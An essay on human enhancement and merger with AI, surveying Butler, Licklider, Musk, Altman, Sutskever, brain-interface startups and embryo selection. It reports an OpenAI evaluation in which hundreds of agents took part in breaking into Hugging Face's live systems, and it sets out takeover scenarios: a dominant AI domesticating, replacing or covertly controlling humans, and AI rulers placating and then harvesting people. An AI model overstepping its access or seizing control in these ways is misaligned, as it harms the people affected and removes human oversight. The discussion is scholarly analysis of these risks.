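# Human enhancement, merging with AI, and the risk of people becoming instruments of a dominant AI

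## What the question is and the range of possible outcomes

People who expect AI to surpass human ability disagree about what should become of humans. Some propose enhancement, raising human abilities above their usual range by genetic, medical or technical means. Others propose merger, joining human minds with AI so that people can keep pace with it. The opposing fear is that an AI too powerful to overrule might keep people, breed them, redesign them or put them to work for its own ends, or might have no use for them. Both the hope and the fear predate the digital computer.

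### Butler's horses and dogs

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's ideas to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He had obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. Butler suggested that machines form a new kingdom of life after the vegetable and the animal, and that their usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays for plants and animals. He thought each improvement gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to serve them as intellect has served humans. In time, he expected, people would become the inferior race and would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to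 man".

Butler thought man would be "probably better off" under the machines than in his present wild state. People treat their animals kindly on the whole, and he expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, and to make their dead parts into new machines. This dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Butler thought that prospect remote, though he noted that people would like nothing better than to bring it about.

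Later in the letter, Butler observed that every day more men were spending their lives tending machines, and he called for the destruction of every machine without exception. If readers found that impossible, he argued, it proved that their servitude had begun and that they were "absolutely acquiescent" in it. He thus described the same arrangement first as a comfortable home and a page later as slavery, and he never reconciled the two.

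Butler recalled in a preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part he wrote of that satirical novel. The Erewhonians have destroyed most of their machinery because a scholar convinced them that machines would supplant the human race. Another scholar argued that machines are extra limbs, parts of the human body that lie outside it, which is close to what advocates of merger say now. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a preface printed in *Erewhon or Over the Range* he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin, but he also described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". The comparison with the horse and the dog is also an analogy, and it holds only so far as an AI would depend on people the way a farmer depends on livestock.

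### Licklider's fig tree

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) offered the friendlier image of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva feeds inside the tree, and neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped to couple human brains and computers about as tightly.

In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, converting measurements into comparable form, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He knew this was a sample of one. Most of that work was clerical, and he proposed giving it to computers. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results, and step in when something very improbable happened.

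Admirers of the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" tend to forget how much Licklider hedged this division of labour. He wrote that men would set the goals "at least in the early years". A program could already prove theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He intended the partnership for the period before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little military thinking of their own before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

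He also noticed that the designers of some computer systems of his day had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving the remaining operators to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis, because the people in them were there "more to help than to be helped".

### Terms

Enhancement has a narrower sense in ethics than the one above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), writers on the subject usually mean biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The same technique can be treatment or enhancement, depending on its use. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

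Symbiosis is a close and lasting association of two different kinds of being. In everyday speech the word suggests that both benefit, but biologists also use it when only one does. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* explains that they commonly distinguish mutualism, in which both partners benefit, from commensalism, in which one benefits and the other is unaffected, and from parasitism, in which one benefits and the other is harmed. Designers of AI systems generally have mutualism in mind. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, a design scheme for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, treats person and AI as a coupled system but insists on the user's right to endorse, contest and override what the AI does.

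Merger goes further, with a human mind and an AI thinking and acting as one system. The boundary between symbiosis and merger is not sharp. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes something better called symbiosis, because the human still weighs the AI's contributions against their own expertise and experience. But it also calls the human and AI a single "coupled epistemic unit", meaning that they come to know things jointly, which sounds like merger.

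Domestication is the most contested of these terms. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared about fifty published definitions and found no agreement on whether one organism must control the other, whether both must benefit, or whether the keeper must breed the other on purpose. In Butler's century the test was reproduction under human control, and many modern definitions keep that criterion, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*. From here on, domestication means changing a species over generations, by controlling its breeding, to suit its keeper, so a tame wild animal does not qualify. Domestication changes temperament as well as bodies, and in animals it begins with docility, a reduced fear of humans, as *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* notes.

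Agency is the ability to form one's own aims and act on them effectively. An instrument is a person whose life or work serves another's ends under an arrangement that the person has no real power to change or leave. Someone who could neither resign from a job nor renegotiate it would be an instrument even if content, but an employee who is free to resign from a dull job is not. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A dominant AI is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that humans can no longer overrule or remove, whether or not it treats them well.

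### The outcomes

Writers have drawn up several lists of possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, ranging from a "benevolent dictator" to a "zookeeper". The table below uses fewer types and compares them by who sets the goals, who controls changes to human bodies and births, and whether people can leave.

| Outcome | What happens | Who sets the goals | Who controls changes to bodies and births | Can people leave? |
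|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as tool | People use AI and can switch it off | People | People | Yes |
| Symbiosis | People and AI stay separate but rely on each other | People at first, later perhaps both | People | Yes, at a cost that grows with reliance |
| Merger | A human mind and an AI act as one system | The joined system; which part prevails is in dispute | The joined system, and whoever maintains its AI part | Doubtful, since leaving may mean losing part of one's mind |
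| Guardianship | A dominant AI rules people and looks after them | The AI, with some choices left to people | The AI, even if it chooses not to interfere | Only if the AI allows it |
| Domestication | A dominant AI breeds people to suit itself | The AI | The AI | No, and later generations may not want to |
| Use as labour | A dominant AI puts people to work | The AI | The AI, as far as the work requires | No |
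| Replacement | AI takes over and humans die out | The AI | The AI, until births cease | No |

A real future could mix these types, with some people merged with AI and others under guardianship. The questions also miss distinctions that people care about. For example, the last row includes both Tegmark's "conquerors", AIs that get rid of humanity as a nuisance, and his "descendants", AIs that replace it gently and leave people proud of their successors.

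The column on bodies and births separates guardianship from domestication. A ruling AI that leaves human reproduction alone resembles a strict government or a pet owner. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said that people might be lucky to be kept as pets. If the AI decides who has children and with which traits, it also has power over people who do not yet exist. Humans tried this in the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which used socially biased controls and inducements to "breed better people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this history as one reason why advocates of enhancement often carry the burden of proof.

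### Comfort without control

The table has no question about whether people are happy. In *How It Could Go*, Globaia, a group that makes visual maps of global change, plots 26 possible futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. Most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. Globaia's placement of each scenario is a judgement, not evidence of how likely it is. The map needs two axes because control and wellbeing do not always go together. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people approve. His "protector god" scenario is harder to assess because people would sincerely give the wrong answer if asked who sets the goals. The AI intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

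*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) estimates that a sufficiently advanced AI would need almost none of its resources to keep humans happy or well. If so, good treatment by a dominant AI would reveal little about what it meant to do with people later.

### How one outcome becomes another

Biologists who study symbiosis face a similar difficulty. *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* warns that labels such as mutualism and parasitism describe a relationship at one moment, and that the relationship may change. A partner that helps under some conditions can do harm under others.

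People can become instruments of AI even if no AI is dominant. The political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots. A person starts by asking a chatbot for help with a goal and ends up choosing goals that the chatbot handles well. Licklider noticed something similar in his own work in 1957, before he had a computer. He found that, to an embarrassing extent, he was choosing what to attempt based on whether the clerical work was feasible.

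In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) formally tested Butler's own safeguard, the machines' need of people. They modelled competing lineages of AI systems, each a family of copies that share the same underlying technology. Some copies use part of their resources to help humans, and the rest devote everything to making more copies. The need for people does not by itself favour the helpers, because every lineage gains when humans thrive, including those that contributed nothing. But helpers can gain an advantage if a fault hits a whole lineage at once and people choose to restore the systems that have helped them. They lose that advantage if people cannot tell helpers from the rest, or if the AIs learn to restore themselves.

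In one set of simulations, the AIs could partly restore themselves, and chance decided the outcome. Two runs with identical settings ended differently because breakdowns struck at different times. Humans flourished in the run with five breakdowns in the first human generation, which kept AI numbers growing slowly, but in the run with only one, the AIs multiplied too fast and the human population dwindled toward zero. Humans came out ahead in 52 percent of 1,000 such runs. That figure depends on parameters nobody knows how to measure, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theory, not forecasts. Despite this uncertainty, a partnership can turn into replacement without either side changing its intentions.

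Guardianship can end the same way. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems built to run companies take over as the government after a world war. The surviving humans lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to placate them. The rulers build a robot economy that needs no people, then begin to harvest living things, including humans, for materials and fuel. The survivors miss the change because they no longer have any power to investigate. The story shows why the column on leaving matters even to people who do not currently want to leave, though it is not evidence of how likely this outcome is.

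### Where things stand

In late 2026, AI systems work as agents on long tasks, alone or in very large groups. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in one of OpenAI's capability evaluations that year took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People still largely decide which systems to deploy, fund and copy, so no AI is yet dominant in the sense defined above.

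People disagree sharply about what should come next. Advocates of merger hold that people can keep up with AI only by joining with it, perhaps eventually through brain implants. Others want to make people smarter first and hold back superintelligence until that is done. Some evolutionary theorists think humans and AI could become a composite individual, a unit made of once separate partners that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Defenders of benevolent AI rule believe people could live well under a ruler they cannot remove, while their critics consider this domination, however kind the ruler is. Some writers warn that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, might breed or redesign people to fit those goals. Many others who fear misaligned AI expect it to find no lasting use for people. Much of the disagreement is about who would control a merged person and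 AI, how far people already act under AI direction, and whether they could keep the power to refuse or undo such arrangements.

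## The case for merging people with AI

Advocates of merger share a fear with many of its critics: that people will have little say over the future once a separate AI far exceeds them. They have mostly made their case in interviews, talks and blog posts, where they tend to skip steps. With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and nobody is likely to stop it.
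2. Where two kinds of being share a world, the much weaker kind loses its influence over what happens there.
3. A person joined closely enough to an AI shares its power, and so no longer belongs to the weaker kind.
4. People can develop the means of joining in time and at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore people should join.

The case for merging starts from the expectation that people will build machines smarter than themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended this expectation in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, where he attributed the assumption that it will never happen to arrogance and a failure of imagination. He thought the process probably couldn't be stopped, because science eventually achieves whatever physics permits. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* adds a political reason. It argues that effective limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance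 and coercion, so people will probably accept the risk, and that they will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world.

Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues from the history of primates that weaker beings lose out. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that once Homo sapiens became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats, and he counts even the remaining jungles as something like big cages. Humans did this because they wanted the land, and they didn't need to hate gorillas to do it. Altman's argument is narrower. He expects conflict because two species would both want to be the dominant one and only one can be, so his argument doesn't apply to an AI with no wish for dominance, though Musk's still does. But Musk's argument relies on a single precedent, and gorillas didn't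 help design humans or choose what humans would want.

The case for merging depends most on the claim that a person joined to an AI shares its power, but this is the claim advocates have defended least. A person might keep pace with the AI and still have no say in what it does. Advocates disagree about what would give the person control.

### The versions people hold

Musk's case for merging rests on speed. At the World Government Summit in Dubai, he said the merger was "mostly about the bandwidth", the speed of the connection between a brain and its digital counterpart, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI*. He stressed output, where people are slowest. In 2024 he said that people communicate at a few bits per second while AI can manage terabits, so an AI would get bored waiting for them, as if it were "talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024).

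Musk has also explained why he thinks the AI would stay on the person's side. In a 2017 interview quoted in Naomi Bashkansky's *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), he said the AI would relate to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older structures behind emotion and drives. Under a tight symbiosis, he said, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". He told Axios that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on top of human cognition.

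The comparison is attractive because the cortex is far more capable than the older parts of the brain, yet much of its activity serves the drives those parts produce. Nobody knows how the brain manages this. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put a similar idea to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever found it "really mysterious" how evolution encodes high-level desires and knew of no good hypothesis. Engineers who wanted to reproduce this arrangement with an AI on top would have no design to copy.

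Musk also has a political aim. He told Axios that he wanted to democratise intelligence so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise digital intelligence. He has kept to the safety argument for years. Eva Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

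Altman uses the word "merge" much more loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, he wrote, or people could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believed the merge had begun by 2017, citing as evidence that phones control what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. This is odd evidence for a process that is supposed to preserve human influence, since all of it concerns machines steering people.

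Altman thought that only some kinds of merge would do. He wrote that people can either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He wanted "one team" whose members all care about one another, and he called for worldwide coordination, but he did not explain how the team would work. He has also described a more extreme merge. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recalls that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it.

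Ray Kurzweil, the AI scientist known for predicting a "singularity" in which technology lets people transcend the limits of their biological brains, relies less on fear in his case for merging. In September 2026 he joined the start-up Subsense as an adviser, and Oreskovic (2026) reported his remarks at the announcement in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Kurzweil said the point of humans is "to go to greater frontiers", and he wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because a device outside the head slows people's access to AI. His argument would hold even if a separate AI were perfectly safe, but merging would then be an attractive option, and people content without it would have no reason to hurry.

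D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, urged people to "eat the AI" in *Why humans should merge with AI*, a talk at the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver. He argued from evolution, saying that the merger of humans and AI would be the next "major transition", the biologists' term for events such as the joining of simple cells into complex ones. Much of the talk was prediction, as he expects people to merge with AI whether or not anyone persuades them.

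Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, hopes first that the earliest extremely powerful AIs will care about sentient life. If they do, he thinks things could go well for quite some time. He worries about the long run, because political arrangements don't last. In the scenario that concerns him, every person has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends a short report, to which the person replies, "Great, keep it up." That person no longer takes part in their own affairs, and Sutskever considers the position precarious. His solution, which he said he did not like, is for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", so that they understand whatever the AI understands.

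Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI as protection against an AI that might push people aside. Sutskever worries that even if AIs mean well, people who no longer understand what is happening cannot remain participants in it. This seems to me the best version of the argument, but it also demands the most from the technology. A faster way to send commands to an AI would do little for the people left idle in Sutskever's scenario, because they need the AI's understanding transferred to their brains.

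### What companies are building

Neuralink has done the most work on brain implants in people. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive its implant. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes the operation. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from the neurons they sit against, and a device about the size of a quarter sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. Software infers the intended movement and turns it into a command, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

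Before the operation, Arbaugh tapped at a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant was meant to let him browse the web, send texts and play video games by thought, which would be a large change in his life. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", while other people use chat windows. I would not put it that way, because the implant carries his intentions to a computer, and he uses any chatbot through that computer, as everyone else does.

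By November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial (a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell a device). Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the company did not announce the trial's size or length and that the implant remains investigational. People with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. In 2025, the first participant with ALS, Bradford Smith, could type using brain signals alone. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an active study of decoding words from thought and a planned study on restoring vision. The vision device would have to send signals into the brain, and the page reports a first implant in a blind cat named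 Kaya.

Electrodes detect only the neurons near them. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That is enough to steer a cursor, but too little to capture thoughts, which are spread across many regions. Sensors on the scalp cover much more of the brain, but their recordings are blurred. Several companies have therefore turned to ultrasound, which can penetrate many centimetres of tissue. Active neurons draw more blood, and sound waves scatter off red blood cells, so a computer can map changes in blood flow and infer which regions are active.

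Merge Labs is the richest of these companies and has the least to show. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others, and TechInformed cites reports that the round valued it at about $850 million. Altman is a co-founder. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes a plan to combine ultrasound with proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. The founders would not say how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the obvious route, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, and an external one might follow. Ultrasound can also alter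 brain activity, so the same approach might one day send information into the brain as well as read it out. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

Its rivals are at an early stage too. In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes to be the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made by ultrasound through an intact skull. It shows that enough sound gets through bone to reveal fine anatomy, which had been in serious doubt, but it does not decode thoughts. Bridge Neurotech, which emerged in October with $13.5 million, plans a wearable ultrasound reader and was enrolling volunteers for its first human study, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. The volunteers do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. Bridge's founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip that Neuralink used in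 its first implants.

Conduit records people's brain activity with sensors outside the skull and trains a model to predict what they were doing, such as what text they were writing. It is betting that more data will improve these predictions. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 to become a founding researcher at Conduit, reports that the predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. They are scored by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers, each representing a meaning, point in the same direction. Each tenfold increase in data yields about the same improvement, so the gains are regular but require more and more data. A rising average score also doesn't show how often the decoded text is what the person meant.

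Bashkansky places the technology in its "GPT-2 era", after OpenAI's 2019 language model, which wrote fluent but unreliable prose. Her forecasts are much bolder. In a scenario for 2027 that she calls optimistic but highly plausible, a worker in a headband glances at a badly labelled chart and feels confused, and within seconds an AI agent receives a written request to fix it. She predicts that by 2030 AI models will take in encoded thoughts directly, including mental images, and Conduit will start work on writing to the brain. By 2035, she expects the AI to feel like another limb. She argues that the decoder would not have to be accurate, because a language model that knows the context can correct it, much as a map corrects a noisy GPS signal. That is sensible engineering, but it means part of each decoded "thought" would be the model's guess at what the wearer wanted to say.

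In Subsense's design, a person would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, as with an allergy spray. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and has experimented on mice. The cap it showed in September 2026 was a non-working mock-up.

Nothing here comes close to transmitting understanding from an AI to a person, which Sutskever's version needs. Sutskever also estimated that an AI could learn as well as a human, and so go on to become superhuman, in five to twenty years. A merger that depends on discoveries not yet made could easily arrive after the AI it was meant to keep up with. AI may speed up the research, and OpenAI has promised to help Merge Labs with its models, but AI would presumably speed up its own development too. Sutskever can tolerate a late merger because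 he is counting on well-disposed AIs to keep things stable in the meantime, a fallback that Musk and Altman lack.

### Medicine and enhancement

Every Neuralink trial is for people with a serious impairment. The company markets its chip as a way to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) set that phrase beside Musk's testimony about symbiosis. Both descriptions can be sincere, but the medical results support only the medical one. Controlling a cursor by thought greatly helps people who cannot move their hands, but adds almost nothing for everyone else. Even for patients, the implant works around the injury without restoring movement, sensation or natural speech.

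Musk has proposed one concrete test of enhancement, which is whether someone with an implant can beat a professional video-game player. In August 2024 he was fairly confident this would happen within a year or two, because the implant would cut reaction time. In October 2025, according to the investor research site Sacra, he was still saying that it "won't be long" before recipients outperform most humans at fast games, which is an easier target than beating professionals. A win would show that an implant can speed up reactions, but the argument for merger requires people and AI to share intelligence.

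Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", since the technologies that restore a lost function will eventually create new ones. He is probably right about the hardware, but the reasons for accepting risk differ more sharply between the two uses. A person with ALS may reasonably let a surgeon open their skull for the chance to type, whereas a healthy office worker has much more to lose and can already use a keyboard. Biederman says that implanted interfaces have reached only around one hundred people. This is why the newer companies are so keen to avoid surgery. Merge Labs will begin with patients, but Bridge's first study accepts healthy adults, and Conduit's imagined user is a programmer at work. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the announcement of its stake, mentions no patients and describes a future way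 for "anyone to seamlessly interact with AI".

### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that even if the technology works, people who choose a deep enough merger with AI might not survive to benefit from it.

Many enthusiasts think of a person as a pattern of information, like a program that could run on different hardware. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. If a machine scanned someone's brain and ran the pattern on a computer while the original person walked away, there would be two of them, and they could not both be the person who was scanned. Having the pattern is therefore not enough to be the person. Even without copying, radical enhancement changes the pattern by rewriting memory, personality and ways of reasoning, and nobody has a principled account of how much a person can change and still exist. Schneider also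 leaves open whether chips can support consciousness. If they cannot, someone who replaced their brain tissue with chips piece by piece might gradually stop being conscious while behaving as before. She advises caution because the mistake would be fatal and the person would no longer exist to report it.

One reply is that people already survive enormous change. A woman of eighty shares few thoughts and not many memories with the girl she was at six, yet most of us count them as one person because the change was gradual. But gradualness alone cannot settle whether a person survives, since dementia is gradual too. Derek Parfit argued more radically in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuation of memory, intention and character, which comes in degrees, rather than strict identity. On his view, a merged successor who kept most of these would give a person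 most of what they had reason to want. This supports the case for a mild merger, but the support is weaker if the AI part brings new aims.

The most practical reply is that present devices, such as Neuralink's threads and Conduit's headband, do not replace any part of the brain. Musk also imagines the AI as an extra layer over an intact cortex. I think this answers Schneider for anything now being built. It does not apply to uploading, where no brain remains. Torres argues that uploaded minds could share memories so freely that the boundaries between individuals would blur, and that they would amount to a new species.

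It is also unclear how long the artificial layer would remain an addition to the person rather than a replacement. The biological brain cannot get much faster, so a joined system would have to do nearly all of its thinking in the artificial part to keep pace with a superintelligence, leaving the brain with a small and shrinking share. A merger light enough to preserve the person would probably fail to keep up, but a heavier one might not preserve the person even if it did keep up. Advocates have not yet said what degree of merging would achieve both goals.

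### Pressure to adopt

Phoenix predicted in a TED talk that people will merge with AI to keep up with others who already have (reproduced in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). "Someone you work with will get it first," he said. The rest will hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". His forecast also works as an objection to merger, since a choice people make to avoid falling behind is not very free.

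Part of the benefit of an implant is an advantage over other people. If one lawyer in a firm gets an implant and drafts twice as fast, she gains on her colleagues. Once they all have one, that advantage disappears, but each still carries the surgical risk and depends on a supplier. The whole firm could end up worse off even if everyone acted sensibly. Other benefits do not cancel out, however. If researchers with implants found a cure for a disease, people without implants would benefit too. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the benefit is competitive and how much is shared, which nobody can measure before the devices exist.

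Torres is troubled by the gradual loss of resistance that Phoenix takes for granted, and warns that many people are getting used to the push to digitise the world and humanity with it. But Torres objects most strongly to exclusion, asking who will own the computers on which digital minds run and who will have the chance to merge. Torres is sure that the technology's billionaires would never let the masses join them, and cites their gated communities and apocalypse bunkers. These are better evidence of their attitudes than of their business plans. Mikhail Shapiro of Merge Labs wants "as many people as possible" to use its technology, and a company with investors to repay has a strong reason to want that. Exclusion seems more likely with uploading, which might stay scarce, and pressure to adopt seems more likely with a cheap headband, though the question of ownership applies to both.

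Defenders of merger can reply that the pressure comes from AI agents, with which an unaided worker will have to compete whether or not any colleague gets an implant. A ban on implants would leave that worker just as exposed to this competition. Governments could forbid employers to require a device, but would find it harder to stop them from rewarding the output of workers who use one. The reply about AI agents is a good one, but it also raises doubts about whether humanity would merge freely. According to the argument for merger, humanity must join with AI or lose its influence, and Phoenix's colleague at the next desk puts an office worker under the same kind of pressure on a smaller scale. Anyone who doubts that the office worker chooses freely has the same reason to doubt it of humanity. An implant also differs from a smartphone in practice, because its owner can't leave it in a drawer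 for the weekend.

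## The case for making people smarter before building superintelligent AI

Some people who fear that AI will surpass humans want to delay it and make humans smarter first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose shutting down the companies racing to build superintelligence. During the halt, biologists would look for ways to make some people much smarter without having to merge them with machines, and those people would work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

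Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humans can in principle solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, but that today's researchers fool themselves too easily. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of nearly knowing how to make gold from actually knowing. They expect a mistake with superintelligence, unlike an alchemist's, to wipe out humanity, so researchers would have to know beforehand whether their idea works. They think people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to succeed when they won't.

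Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and that people who can't solve the problem can't check the answer. Giving the problem to smarter humans would be much less dangerous, because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. The difficulty of checking the answer would partly remain, since the rest of humanity would have to take their word for it.

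Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, and recommend it as one of several things to try after a halt. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) is much surer, calling it "the only way forward for humanity" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. His goal is many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. IQ tests set the average at 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points, so this would mean an IQ of 205. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high, which is far rarer than one in all the people who have ever lived. No test can measure such a score, so the number is best read as meaning well beyond anyone so far.

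### Why the plan turns to embryos

Benson-Tilsen reviews the possible methods and rejects most of them. He dismisses brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce", since nobody knows how to write software whose output would help a brain think. Emulating a brain on a computer carries a worse risk, because a half-finished emulation might itself be a dangerous advance in AI. Editing the genes of adults' brain cells would, on an optimistic estimate, raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood and many cells would never receive the edits.

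That leaves germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genes a child starts life with. One objection is that if a simple genetic change could make people smarter without doing harm, it should already have evolved. Benson-Tilsen answers that natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation, so stronger selection could improve on it. Some of the old drawbacks have also gone. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a burden to people who often went hungry, but it is barely one to people with plenty of food.

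The Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit, promotes this work. In its funding appeal, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, the Project says the main benefit is smarter people who can solve alignment. Its public mission is broader, and *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* puts lower disease risk first. Undark (2026) reported on a gathering the Project convened, whose guests included a fertility specialist and a physics professor who is also a biotech executive. It found "unmistakable interest" in modifying embryos, both to prevent disease and to make people smarter and stronger.

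### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Embryo selection is the only one of these techniques that parents can buy today. In IVF, a clinic collects a woman's eggs, fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory can then take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents choose the embryo with the best score, and the clinic implants it. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, the company Heliospect was the first to offer this specifically for enhancement, and its service could raise a child's IQ by around 3 to 7 points.

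Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much such a choice could achieve. Their reasoning comes down to one formula:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws × 7.5 IQ points × accuracy of the predictor

The first term measures how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average one. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The 7.5 points are a deliberately low figure for the spread among siblings, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the genetic differences it is meant to predict, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, over picking one at random.

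Real predictors have been much less accurate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from real people's genomes and applied the polygenic scores then available. Choosing the best of five embryos gained about 2.5 IQ points. With a perfect predictor the gain would have been 8.7, so the accuracy in Shulman and Bostrom's formula was about 0.29.

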